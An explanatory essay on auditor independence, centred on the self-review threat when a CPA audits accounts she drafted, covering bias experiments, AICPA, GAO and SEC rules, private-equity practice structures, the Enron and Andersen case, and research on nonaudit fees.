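The effect was a modest eight percentage points, but a sentence of instructions produced it. The auditors had no client or fee to lose, and they did not have to justify their answers to anyone. They also had reasons to be on guard against bias. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed.

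Two further experiments, each with 112 members of the public, tested whether people can drop a bias when doing so earns them money. In groups of four, participants played the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their side, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned a bonus if it came close to the value set by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

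The agents knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. The sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. In the other experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of agents were within that range. The private valuations did not differ significantly with how the experimenters paid the agents or how well the agents knew the person they represented. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, were biased.

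None of these people had written the accounts or the valuation they were judging, so the experiments tested the effect of taking a side, not of authorship. But Moore and colleagues offer an explanation that would also apply to authorship. Arguments people have already made for a position come to mind more easily afterwards, and people tend to bring their beliefs into line with what they have done in public. The CPA took a position when she dated the sale in December. If this explanation is right, she would have a side to defend even if Marlow paid her nothing and she disliked Ruth Marlow. However, this is an inference from research on partisans, and the experiments do not test it.

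### Why honesty may not be enough

Accounting's ethics rules require auditors to have integrity, and an auditor who has it will not sign an opinion she thinks is false. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) argued that integrity does not prevent bias that arises while the auditor is interpreting the evidence. They thought bias normally arises at this stage, without the auditor noticing, and that she then sincerely reports her biased judgment. The usual picture, in their account, is that she forms an unbiased judgment and then decides whether to report it truthfully. In the previous section's model, bias lowers d, the chance of finding a misstatement, and an honest auditor's high r does not make up for it.

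The researchers' main evidence comes from experiments on a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants took the role of plaintiff or defendant, read the same case file, and predicted what a judge had awarded. The plaintiffs' predictions were much higher than the defendants', although the predictions could not influence the judge or the other side. Paying people for accurate predictions did not measurably reduce the gap, and neither did having them write an essay arguing the other side's case. After the researchers described the bias and tested that participants understood it, participants expected their opponents to be biased, but not themselves.

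One change that did help was telling people which side they were on only after they had read the file. The gap shrank substantially, and nearly all the pairs settled quickly. This suggests that a preference mostly affects how people read evidence for the first time, and has much less effect on how they judge evidence they have already read.

Auditors may not become less biased by working out their own figure before they see the client's. Moore and colleagues tried something similar with their 139 auditors. They asked half of them for their own valuation before they judged the company's accounting, and it made no significant difference. But those auditors already knew who had hired them. An author is in a worse position, because by the time she audits the December entry she has already read the documents and made up her mind about them.

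Bazerman and colleagues also listed features of auditing that would make the bias worse. Auditors know the managers whom an unfavorable report would hurt, but not the investors whom a false one would hurt. Losing a client hurts immediately, while the consequences of a wrong opinion may come years later or never. Problems in accounts also tend to grow gradually, so an auditor can get used to each small step. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this drift "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how compromised they have become.

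Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore made the argument to a business audience in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), shortly after Congress responded to the accounting scandals with new criminal penalties for fraud. According to the magazine CFO, they worried less about corrupt accountants than about those who fully intend to do things right. Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, notes in a summary that small lapses can escalate, which matters for authors too. An auditor who let something minor pass last year has a reason not to look at it too hard this year.

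The 2002 article used the same 139 auditors as the 2010 paper, so the two are not separate evidence. "Unconscious" is a little too strong for what the experiments found. Moore and colleagues' agents rated their own bias at 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, so they knew it existed, but they could not estimate its size or correct for it. "Impossibility" is also a strong word when the evidence is a gap between 29% and 21%.

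### What training, accountability and lawsuits can do

Practitioners have replied that they already knew this. Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession* argues that every accountant knows bias exists when a lot of money is at stake, and that no law will remove it but strict rules can make it much harder to act on. Bazerman and Loewenstein rejected this kind of answer in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a statement urging the SEC to eliminate the conflicts of interest themselves instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions.

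The opening example in that statement is an odd choice for its purpose. Partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers kept investments in companies the firm audited, although the rule against it was clear and they knew regulators were about to check. That looks more like ignoring a rule than misreading ambiguous evidence, and sanctions may work well against it.

Training can teach the CPA when a sale counts as revenue, and it may be the cheapest way to correct that kind of misunderstanding. But training has done badly at preventing bias toward a preferred answer. Telling people about the bias did not remove it in the lawsuit experiments, and experienced auditors were as easily swayed as new ones.

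Accountability does change auditors' judgments, but the direction depends on whom they answer to. Moore and colleagues cite research by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed (1996), which found that auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favorable report than those who felt accountable to colleagues in their own firm. That supports the practitioners up to a point, since a firm can have its own people review an auditor's work. But in a study of highly experienced auditors, described in a report from the Smith School of Business in Canada, pressure from the audit firm, as well as from the client, reduced their scrutiny of aggressive accounting. Auditors who felt closer to the client proposed smaller corrections. The researchers also found a tipping point, so there seems to be a limit to how far auditors give way.

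Fear of lawsuits and disgrace may make auditors stricter overall and still leave them more lenient toward whoever hired them. The former Andersen auditors rejected the company's accounting nearly three quarters of the time. Several had said they worried that their old firm's fate would reflect badly on them, and this may have made them stricter, although Moore and colleagues had also chosen cases that pushed the limits of the rules. Either way, the gap between the two groups remained.

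The practitioners' best evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Doxey and colleagues found that audit opinions on large American companies are very accurate, which would be surprising if auditors' biases went unchecked. But those companies have finance departments, audit committees and regulators, and their auditors mostly did not write the books. The finding is weaker evidence about a CPA who reviews the ledger she wrote for a fourteen-person cabinet maker.

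### Having to report one's own mistake

Suppose the CPA notices that the December entry is wrong. If the accounts haven't gone out yet, she can correct the ledger with little embarrassment, and the bank gets the right figures. Admitting the mistake is harder if the bank already has the accounts, or if she finds that she made the same mistake last year. An outside auditor would then report that Marlow got the date wrong, but she has to report her own mistake to a client who may replace her and a bank that may sue her.

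The GAO standard for government audits lists, as an example of a self-interest threat, an audit organization discovering a significant error when it evaluates its own earlier professional service. This threat is separate from the self-review threat, so an auditor who did the bookkeeping can be less likely to see an error in it and, if she does see one, have a reason not to report it.

Some invented figures show how the incentives differ. Suppose Marlow's work is worth $20,000 to the CPA, and she will certainly lose it if she admits the mistake. If she hides the mistake and someone finds out, she will owe the bank its whole loss of $250,000. If she thinks only about money, she will admit the mistake when the chance of discovery is above 8%. An outside auditor who finds the same error and faces the same liability might have a one-in-five chance of losing the client for reporting it. That is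 an average cost of $4,000, so the auditor would report the error whenever the chance of discovery is above 1.6%. The outside auditor is under pressure too, because Marlow pays for the audit, but has no mistake of their own to admit.

Liability gives the author a good reason to find her errors before anyone relies on the accounts. Once the accounts are out, it can discourage her from admitting those errors, because an admission may help the other side in court. Journal of Accountancy's *Auditor independence threats and malpractice claims*, a column by a risk specialist at an insurer of accounting firms, lists self-review among the three threats to independence that come up most often in claims against auditors. Plaintiffs usually add an allegation of impaired independence to strengthen a case about something else. The allegation can make the case harder to defend, because juries tend to hold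 a firm more liable when the plaintiff alleges misconduct, and defense lawyers may then be reluctant to go to trial.

The experiments are little help in estimating how often authors stay silent about their own errors, because no participant had to confess one and the private valuations were designed to remove any reason to hide an opinion. The case for a lower r therefore rests on incentives, whereas at least some experiments support a lower d.

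The two are also hard to separate in practice, because the author has to decide whether she has found anything worth reporting. She can conclude that the customer's email settles the date, or that the amount is too small to matter to the bank, without feeling that she is hiding something. GAO's rules leave a similar decision to the auditors whose judgment is in question. If auditors recognize only after issuing a report that their independence was under threat, they should work out whether the report would have been different without the threat. If so, they should tell everyone known to be using it and remove it from their website with a public notice.

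## How the rules treat an auditor who also prepares the accounts

Nobody can measure in advance how much writing part of the accounts will impair an auditor's judgment, so rule-writers decide which jobs an auditor may do for an audit client. The main US rulebooks differ on a common one, drafting a small company's financial statements. A CPA who drafts Marlow Cabinets' statements can usually also audit them under the AICPA's ethics code. She needs an extra safeguard under the government's auditing standards. If Marlow were a public company, she could not do both jobs.

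### How an auditor decides whether to take a job

The AICPA and GAO both use a method of threats and safeguards. Suppose Ruth Marlow asks her auditor to draft this year's statements. The auditor identifies the threats to independence this would create and judges how serious they are. If they are too serious, the auditor applies safeguards, and if no safeguard is enough, the auditor turns down the drafting or gives up the audit.

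The AICPA's *Code of Professional Conduct* (2024) defines a self-review threat as one that arises only from earlier work that the auditor will rely on in a later job. Designing Marlow's website would therefore create no such threat, because the audit does not depend on the website. GAO's slightly different list of threats for government work includes bias from political or social convictions, and the structural threat that arises when an audit office is part of the government body it audits.

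The auditor has to consider threats to independence together as well as one by one, since several small jobs can add up to a large threat. For accounting work, GAO's factors are how much the work could change the statements, how subjective the amounts are, and how involved the client was in the important judgments.

The test is still whether a reasonable third party would think her independent, but this third party is imaginary and very well informed. GAO describes someone who has the skill and experience to evaluate the auditor's judgments and who weighs everything the auditor knows or should know, including the safeguards. Marlow's bank knows much less, so it may distrust an auditor who passes the test. The auditor also applies the test to herself, and Moore and colleagues found that people tend to underestimate their own bias.

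Safeguards can come from the profession and the law, from the client, or from the audit firm. The firm might ask an accountant who took no part in the work to review it, or pay another firm to redo the work and take responsibility for it. The AICPA does not let an auditor rely solely on the client's safeguards to deal with a significant threat.

This method applies only where the rules leave the question open. If the code expressly prohibits a service, the auditor cannot use safeguards to justify providing it.

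### Drafting the accounts from a trial balance

A trial balance lists every account in the ledger with its balance on a given date, with debits in one column and credits in the other. To turn Marlow's trial balance into financial statements, the drafter groups perhaps a hundred accounts into the lines of a balance sheet and an income statement, then writes the explanatory notes.

The two columns of a trial balance should have the same total, but matching totals do not show that the figures are right. The bookkeeper recorded the December order both as a sale and as money owed by the customer, so the columns agree even though the order belongs in January. An auditor who drafts the statements inherits the bookkeeper's error, but she did not make the entry, so she can question it much as an outsider would.

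The drafter uses her own judgment later. Suppose Marlow also owes $90,000 on an old loan that falls due in eight months. She should list it among the debts due within a year. If she puts it with the long-term debts by mistake, Marlow will look better able to pay its bills than it is. She also has to word the note about the builder who is late paying his $60,000. At the audit, she will be checking her own choices.

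The AICPA code allows the auditor to draft the statements if Marlow's management agrees to take on all management responsibilities, evaluate the work and accept responsibility for the results. Management must also name someone with suitable skill, knowledge or experience to oversee the work, preferably a senior manager. The auditor must be satisfied that this person understands the job well enough. Before starting, she must also agree with the client on what the job is and who is responsible for what, and put this in writing. If she reaches the agreement but forgets to write it down, she stays independent but breaks another of the code's rules.

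GAO's standards, known as the Yellow Book, apply to audits of government bodies and of many organizations that receive public money. Suppose Marlow accepts a state training grant that requires such an audit. GAO also requires a competent person to oversee the preparation of the accounts, and the auditor must document how she considered that person's ability. But under the Yellow Book, she can't agree to prepare the accounts without such an overseer, and she must still address any significant threat to her independence that remains.

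GAO treats preparing a full set of financial statements from a trial balance as a significant threat to independence, so under the flowchart in its *Independence Considerations for Preparing Accounting Records and Financial Statements*, an auditor who does this goes directly to choosing safeguards. An auditor who prepares only some lines of the statements first evaluates whether the threat is significant. In both cases, she documents her decisions and may not proceed if no safeguard reduces a significant threat to an acceptable level.

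GAO's examples of safeguards include keeping the people who drafted the statements off the audit team and having an unconnected auditor review both the drafting and the audit. A firm with twenty accountants can do this fairly easily. A CPA who practices alone would have to pay someone outside the practice, and might find it simpler to turn down the drafting work.

**The SEC rule.** If Marlow sold shares to the public, its auditor could not draft the financial statements Marlow files with the SEC. Under Rule 2-01(c)(4), in the SEC's *Qualifications of accountants*, an auditor is not independent if she keeps the client's accounting records, prepares the statements it files, or produces the source data behind them. The only exception is for work whose results the audit can reasonably be expected not to cover, and it is hard to see how the audited statements could qualify.

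Congress put the same ban into law after Enron. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibits an audit firm from providing bookkeeping, or any of seven other named kinds of service, to a public company while auditing it.

The international code of ethics, set by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), likewise forbids auditors to keep the books of clients that are "public interest entities", which include listed companies, banks and insurers. For other clients, the auditor may do the work if it is routine or mechanical and she deals with any remaining threats to her independence. Work is routine or mechanical when the client has already made the necessary judgments and the rest takes little or no professional judgment. One example is drafting financial statements from a trial balance that the client has approved. IESBA's test therefore depends mainly on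 how much judgment the work takes, whereas the AICPA puts more weight on who oversees it.

### Entries, codes, documents and valuations

The rulebooks agree more often on jobs that involve more judgment. The table shows how each one treats an auditor who does one of these jobs for the company she audits.

| Job | AICPA code | Yellow Book | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting all the statements from a trial balance | Allowed with an overseer | Allowed with an overseer and a documented safeguard | Not allowed |
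| Posting entries that management approved | Allowed with an overseer | Allowed with an overseer, plus a safeguard if the threat is significant | Not allowed |
| Choosing account codes without approval | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Creating source documents | Not allowed | Not allowed without management's approval | Not allowed |
| Valuing an asset, if the value is subjective and material | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

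An account code determines where a transaction appears in the accounts. Suppose Marlow pays $4,000 for work on a saw. If the code is for repairs, the whole amount reduces this year's profit. If the code is for machinery, Marlow spreads the cost over several years, so this year's profit is higher. Under the AICPA Code of Professional Conduct, the auditor may enter the payment once Ruth Marlow has chosen or approved the account code, but an auditor who picks it without asking her is no longer independent.

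Much therefore depends on approval, but an owner could approve three hundred entries at once without reading them. The AICPA tries to prevent this for entries the auditor proposes. Before posting one, she should be satisfied that management has reviewed it and understands what it is and how it will affect the financial statements.

Source documents are records showing that a transaction took place, such as customer orders, contracts and payroll time records. If the auditor typed Marlow's dispatch note and later used it to test the date of a sale, her evidence would be a document she wrote herself. The Yellow Book is looser than the AICPA code, since it prohibits creating or changing these documents only "without management approval". The difference should seldom matter to a CPA, who must also follow the AICPA code.

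Suppose Marlow has bought a cabinet hinge design from a retired competitor. Nobody trades such designs, so valuing this one requires forecasting how many hinges Marlow will sell. One competent valuer might say $40,000 and another $120,000. The AICPA does not let the auditor do this valuation if the figure is material to the accounts. It does let her calculate a company's pension liability, because two people who start from the same assumptions and data will get reasonably similar results. The client has to determine or approve the important assumptions.

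This seems a sensible place to draw the line. A second opinion is worth more to the bank when competent people would disagree about a figure, and an auditor who set the figure cannot give one. It adds little beyond catching arithmetic errors when any competent person would get the same answer.

Some of the distinctions are fine. The auditor may print Marlow's checks from records the client has approved, but she may not take on responsibility for signing them, even if only in emergencies. If she finds the December order during the audit, proposing a correction is a normal part of auditing. A reconciliation, such as comparing the ledger with the bank statement to explain the differences, is a separate service with its own conditions. Even ordinary corrections can become a separate service if she makes enough of them, and the code leaves her to judge when that has happened.

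The rules also cover work an auditor did before the audit engagement. Suppose a CPA closed Marlow's 2025 books in January 2026 and chose many of the entries herself. In June, Ruth Marlow asks her to audit the 2026 accounts. Under both the AICPA code and the Yellow Book, she can accept if she did the earlier work before the audit engagement began, it concerned only earlier years, and another firm audited the 2025 accounts. The closing balances for 2025 are the opening balances for 2026, so without the other firm's audit she would be starting from figures that only she had checked.

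### Decisions that belong to management

An auditor may help with Marlow's accounts, but neither the AICPA nor GAO lets her run any part of the business. The AICPA's examples of management responsibilities include setting policy, authorizing transactions, having custody of the client's assets, and accepting responsibility for its internal controls. An auditor who takes on any of these loses her independence, and no safeguard can restore it.

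The list also includes deciding which of the auditor's own recommendations to carry out. Suppose the auditor recommends that a second person check the date of every large sale. Ruth Marlow may agree, refuse, or put it off. If the auditor makes that decision for Marlow, the auditor will be assessing a control next year that she herself proposed and chose.

The AICPA's safeguards for drafting and bookkeeping all depend on somebody at the client who oversees the work and accepts the result. When the auditor makes a management decision in that person's place, nobody at the client is performing the safeguard. This is a reason for a blanket ban, even though some management decisions are small and an outside accountant could review them. The accountant could check whether the decision was a good one, but the auditor would already have committed Marlow to it and would have a reason to defend it.

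The line between advice and decisions is harder to draw in Ruth Marlow's office than in the rules. The AICPA lets an auditor research a new accounting standard, recommend how to apply it, draft the entries and train the client's staff, as long as the auditor does not lead the project or choose which recommendations to follow. An owner who has never disagreed with her accountant will probably accept every recommendation, in which case the accountant has in practice made the decisions, even though the owner approved each one.

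### Why the SEC staff accept no cure

The SEC's accounting staff wrote in a 2022 statement, *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence*, that safeguards cannot mitigate or overcome a violation of the agency's independence rule, even where the AICPA might accept those safeguards. The statement has no legal force of its own. The staff do not give a reason for their position, but it follows from how the rule works.

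The AICPA considers how large a threat is, and safeguards can reduce it. For the services on its list, the SEC considers only whether the auditor provided them. Suppose Marlow is a public company and its auditor drafted its statements. Appointing an excellent overseer and having a second firm review every page would not satisfy the SEC, because the auditor would still have drafted the statements she is auditing.

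A flat prohibition of this kind suits investors, who cannot interview the overseer or read the auditor's files and can rely on the rule without doing so. It also disqualifies auditors whose safeguards would have worked. That drawback is easier to justify for a large company, which can afford to pay someone else to write its accounts, than for a fourteen-person cabinet maker.

The SEC's list of banned services is not exhaustive. Under its general standard, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that she cannot be impartial. The SEC is guided by four considerations, including whether a relationship puts the auditor in the position of auditing her own work. The SEC staff complained that some firms use the list as a checklist and ignore the general standard. But the SEC has rarely brought cases under that standard alone. The staff counted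 four in the previous decade, all against Ernst & Young.

The SEC has also enforced the ban on preparing accounts against much smaller firms. In December 2014 it sanctioned eight audit firms that had prepared financial statements for brokerage firms they were auditing. The auditors had generally taken figures from their clients' documents and turned them into statements and notes, which is very close to drafting from a trial balance. Brokerage firms come under the SEC's independence rule even when they are small and privately owned. The AICPA code could have allowed the same work for a cabinet maker of the same size, provided someone suitable oversaw it. Preparing the statements was itself a violation, so the SEC did not need to find an error in them.

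A private company can face the same problem when it decides to sell shares. The SEC applies its full rule to the most recent year in a company's first filing and its general standard to the earlier years. If Marlow's auditor had drafted last year's statements, even with an overseer and the right paperwork, Marlow might have to pay another firm to audit that year again. The SEC's staff therefore urge companies planning to go public to consider early which services their auditor provides.

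### An overseer who could not do the work

The AICPA code and the Yellow Book both require the overseer to understand the work, but she does not need the expertise to do or redo it. Ruth Marlow can therefore oversee the drafting of financial statements that she could not have drafted herself.

Critics can fairly say that this makes the safeguard empty. If the auditor puts the $90,000 loan in the wrong part of the balance sheet, Ruth Marlow may look at it and not notice the mistake. If she asks about it, the auditor will explain the choice, and an auditor who has misunderstood the rule will pass the misunderstanding on to her. The auditor also judges whether the overseer is good enough, and has a financial reason to be generous, because deciding that Ruth Marlow is not would mean giving up either the drafting or the audit.

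The code is also slightly inconsistent with its own general method. Under the code, an auditor may not rely solely on the client's safeguards when a threat is significant, yet most of the conditions for drafting accounts are commitments by the client. The auditor must assess the overseer, avoid management decisions and record the agreement. These conditions may be enough if drafting creates only a minor threat, but GAO treats drafting complete statements as a significant one. The two rulebooks therefore disagree mainly about how serious the threat is before any safeguards are applied.

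Ruth Marlow, however, knows things the auditor does not, such as when the loan falls due, which customers are difficult, and that the big December order was still in the workshop at New Year. She will miss errors that come from misunderstanding an accounting rule, but she may catch errors of fact that the auditor would not notice.

GAO asks for somewhat more than a general understanding. It lists signs that management can oversee the work, including being able to tell whether the results are reasonable and to recognize a material error. An owner who can do that provides a real check, even if she could not write any of the notes to the accounts. But GAO offers these as indicators, and the auditor still has to judge whether the owner meets them.

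The argument for letting auditors draft small companies' accounts is that these companies need the help. Marlow's part-time bookkeeper may be good at recording invoices but poor at drafting financial statements. If the auditor isn't allowed to draft them, Marlow has to pay a second accountant or rely on the bookkeeper. The auditor might make so many fewer mistakes than the bookkeeper that the bank is better off with her draft, even though she is worse at checking her own work than someone else's.

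We can test this with the figures from the earlier loan example, where an outsider found and reported 76% of misstatements and an author found and reported 21% of her own. Suppose that among 1,000 companies like Marlow, 80 have a material error in the ledger. If the bookkeepers draft the statements, they add a material error at 60 of the other companies. If the auditors draft them, they add one at only 10 of the others.

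When the bookkeepers draft the accounts, the auditors review only other people's work and miss 24% of the 140 errors, or about 34. When the auditors draft the accounts, they miss 24% of the 80 ledger errors, or about 19, and 79% of their own 10 drafting errors, or about 8. That leaves about 27 missed errors, so the bank is better off. At these rates, having the auditors draft helps the bank whenever they make fewer than about 30% as many drafting errors as the bookkeepers would.

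The best result comes from hiring a separate accountant who is as good at drafting as the auditor. The auditors would then miss 24% of 90 errors, or about 22. A good overseer can get close to this for much less money. If she catches half of the drafting errors that the auditor would leave in, the number of missed errors falls from 27 to 23. To match a separate accountant, she would have to catch about 70% of them, which would be hard for someone who could not have drafted the statements.

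These figures are invented, and a different ratio of drafting errors would change the answer, but they suggest that the compromise makes most sense where the client has kept its own ledger, the auditor only drafts, and the owner reads the result with some care. The case for it is much weaker if the auditor also proposed most of the entries, because many of the ledger errors are then her own. Ruth Marlow would have to catch far more of the errors herself before approving the accounts, and she is probably no better at finding them.

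Even with an overseer, the bank may think it is reading an outsider's check of Marlow's own work, because the standard audit report does not disclose who drafted the accounts. The bank can ask who drafted them, but only if it knows that this matters.

### Private-equity owners and other changes in 2025 and 2026

All these rules depend on knowing who the auditor is, which private-equity investment in accounting firms has made less clear. O'Bannon (2026) notes in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Revised Ethics Guidance for Alternative Practice Structures* that CPAs must own at least a majority of a firm that performs audits. An investor who wants to buy into such a business can split it in two, so that the CPAs keep the audit firm and the investor buys the company that does the tax and consulting work. This is a common form of what the profession calls an "alternative practice structure".

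Suppose the firm that audits Marlow splits in this way, and the investor's company takes over the bookkeeping clients, including Marlow. One company then writes Marlow's books and a formally separate one audits them, but the two may share an office, a computer system and much of their staff, and the audit firm may be unable to operate without the other company. If the investor also owns part of Marlow, the auditor depends on someone who gains when Marlow's accounts look good.

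The SEC staff warned in a 2022 statement that these structures could undermine independence. On December 19, 2025, the AICPA's ethics committee voted to seek comments, due April 30, on new rules for them (AICPA, 2025). Knickrehm, Vargo and Jean-Baptiste (2026) called the proposed revisions substantial in their client alert, *AICPA Proposes Significant Changes to Ethics Rules Governing Private Equity Investments*.

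The state boards of accountancy, which license CPAs, and their association, NASBA, objected to the first draft. They thought it did too little about independence in appearance and was too complex to apply and enforce consistently. According to NASBA, they sent more than a third of the 81 letters the committee received.

The committee's task force rewrote the draft for a meeting in August 2026. Under the new version, an investor who controls the associated company automatically counts as a "network firm", meaning a firm so closely linked to the auditor that independence rules extend to it. The earlier draft made this depend on whether the two cooperated. Under the new version, how much the audit firm depends on the associated company also matters, whatever services that company sells. If the investor controls or significantly influences that company, the audit firm may not audit any other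 business in the investor's structure that the investor significantly influences, however small.

At the same meeting, the committee discussed a ban on audit clients investing in the firms that audit them, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC to continue discussions on alternative practice structures*. The committee planned to take up a second draft in October, and by November 3 the AICPA was asking for comments on revised guidance. NASBA had expected the comment period to run 120 days, until around mid-February 2027. These proposals would affect who counts as part of the auditor's firm, and therefore whose bookkeeping the rules treat as the auditor's own.

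The SEC is also reviewing its guidance. Its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denied media reports that the agency will relax its independence rules (Ho, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). He said his office is examining the rules because new issues could affect auditors' objectivity. The Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders* describes a three-step plan that begins with updating the staff's published answers to common questions.

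Hohl would also like fewer overlapping rules. The PCAOB's own ethics rules for auditors of public companies, adopted temporarily more than two decades ago, now conflict with newer versions of the same requirements. According to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026), Hohl suggested in May that the PCAOB revise or rescind them, since independence rules are the SEC's responsibility.

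## Whether selling other services has harmed audits

Congress passed the 2002 bans largely because of Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned slightly more from its other work for the company than from the audit, and it helped design transactions that it then audited. Researchers have since compared thousands of companies to see whether such work makes audits worse. Their results conflict, and the studies deal much more with large fees than with auditors checking their own work.

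### What Andersen did for Enron

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, according to a U.S. Senate report of July 2002. About $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, testified at a U.S. House hearing that only $13 million was for consulting, and that most of the rest was for tax work, audit-related work and jobs that only an auditor could do.

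Andersen also advised on Enron's most complicated transactions. It billed $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco partnerships, and about $1.3 million for work on four entities known as the Raptors.

Enron created the Raptors to protect its reported profit when its investments lost value. If an investment fell by $100 million, a Raptor would owe Enron $100 million, and Enron would report no net loss. But the Raptors owned little except Enron shares and contracts to receive more of them. If Enron's share price fell too, the Raptors could not pay.

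Enron also gave the Raptors shares, or promises of shares, in exchange for IOUs. It then counted the IOUs as an increase in its equity, the part of a company's value that belongs to its shareholders. Andersen had advocated the accounting method used for the Raptors. In autumn 2001 it decided the method broke accounting rules, and Enron had to cut its equity by $1.2 billion. Enron cut its reported earnings since 1997 by $586 million and filed for bankruptcy on December 2, as the Congressional Research Service (2002) recounts.

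This looks like a self-review threat that came true, because Andersen recommended a method and then had to judge it. But there are other explanations for the failure, and several may be right at once.

One explanation is that Enron deceived its auditor. Under the rules of the time, Enron could leave an entity like Chewco out of its accounts only if independent outsiders had put in at least 3% of the entity's capital. Hart Energy's *Enron's SPEs, Andersen, SEC and FASB* reports Berardino's account that Enron gave the auditors information showing that about $11.4 million in Chewco came from an unrelated financial institution, and that Andersen learned only later of a separate agreement involving cash collateral. Berardino blamed missing information for 80% of the restatement connected with such entities, and an honest error by Andersen for the other 20%. He was defending his firm, but Enron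 could also have deceived an auditor that sold it only audits.

According to the Senate report, some of Andersen's own staff also repeatedly raised concerns about the Raptors, but Andersen did not take those concerns to Enron's board. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work. In the earlier formula, this suggests a low r, the chance of reporting a problem, more than a low d, the chance of finding one. The audit fee alone, $25 million, gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

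Enron's mix of fees was not unusual either. It paid 1.08 times as much for other services as for the audit. When companies had to publish these figures in 2001, over half reported paying their auditors more for other services than for the audit, according to Stanford GSB (2001). The total Enron paid Andersen was more remarkable. Andersen expected it to reach about $100 million a year, according to *Auditor Independence*, a law review article.

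The Raptor error further complicates the story because most of it had not yet gone through an annual audit, although Andersen had been advising on the Raptors all along. The SEC's chief accountant, Robert Herdman, testified that about $170 million of the IOUs wrongly counted as equity arose in 2000 and $830 million in 2001. Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002) reproduces a statement in which Andersen pointed out that it never audited the 2001 accounts.

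Investors seem to have blamed the quality of Andersen's work more than its consulting. Chaney and Philipich (2002) found that after Andersen admitted shredding documents, the share prices of its other clients fell, with a steeper fall for clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron. But they could not show that investors questioned Andersen's independence because of the nonaudit fees it charged those clients.

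### The argument over evidence in 2000

The SEC had debated this question a year before Enron collapsed. Consulting and similar services earned the five largest accounting firms more than $15 billion in 1999, about half of their revenue, compared with 13% in 1981. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, which announced its new rule, describes almost 3,000 comment letters and testimony from nearly 100 witnesses.

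Opponents argued that nobody had shown nonaudit services harmed audits. The SEC replied that such proof would rarely surface even if the harm was real. Auditors seldom admit to bias, confidentiality orders keep evidence from lawsuits out of public view, and the SEC knows only about failures that somebody discovers. It compared the demand for proof to asking whether every fire code violation ends in a catastrophic fire.

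That is a fair defense of a preventive rule, but it doesn't establish how much harm the rule prevents, which matters when the rule also has drawbacks.

Opponents also doubted that auditors depended much on income from consulting. Consulting for audit clients made up only 10% of the big firms' revenue, and almost three quarters of audit clients bought no consulting from their auditor. The SEC answered that a firm and its partners have different incentives. If an audit fails, the whole firm shares the damage to its reputation, but the income from a client goes mainly to one partner and one office.

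The SEC listed bookkeeping among the services that compromise an auditor "regardless of the size of the fees", because of the self-review threat. For this it relied on reasoning about human nature and cited no study of auditors who had kept their clients' books.

Palmrose, an auditing professor, and a co-author later called the episode a failure of the regulatory process. They objected that the SEC had used fee disclosure to tell companies that large nonaudit fees alone indicate a lack of independence. Both had served on the O'Malley Panel, which studied the effectiveness of audits and had failed to agree on whether the independence rules needed changing. Palmrose's university chair is named after PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the firms that stood to lose business.

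The SEC decided to prohibit some nonaudit services rather than all of them. It also made companies publish what they paid their auditors, which gave researchers the data they had lacked.

### What researchers found in the fees

*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) was among the first studies to use the new fee figures. An early version covered over 4,000 companies that published fees between February and June 2001. The researchers could not observe whether an auditor had given in to a client, so they looked for signs that managers had adjusted profits.

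One sign that managers had adjusted earnings was a profit that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. If analysts expect 50 cents a share and many companies report 50 or 51 but few report 49, some managers have probably changed their accounts to add the extra cent.

Another was large "discretionary accruals". An accrual records income or a cost at a different time from when the cash is paid. Marlow's December order is an example, because the bookkeeper recorded the sale before the customer paid. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be from figures such as its sales growth and the equipment it owns. They call the difference between the actual and estimated accruals discretionary, on the theory that managers may have chosen it.

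Frankel and colleagues found both signs more often at companies that paid higher nonaudit fees and less often at companies that paid higher audit fees. Among the quarter of companies that paid the most in nonaudit fees, share prices fell by 0.4% on the day the fees were disclosed.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, challenged these results. They adjusted for company performance, because an unusually good or bad year produces unusual accruals even if nobody manipulates them, and their results on accruals differed from the original ones. They also found no statistically significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts, and a different market reaction to the disclosures.

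Other researchers asked whether the fee effect was confined to certain companies. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners?* describes a study that added measures of corporate governance to fee data from 2000 and 2001, covering more than 5,000 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year). In the published version, Larcker and Richardson (2004) found that a higher share of nonaudit fees was associated with larger discretionary accruals in only about 8.5% of the sample, mostly smaller companies with few institutional investors. An average across all companies could easily hide a problem of that size or make it look widespread.

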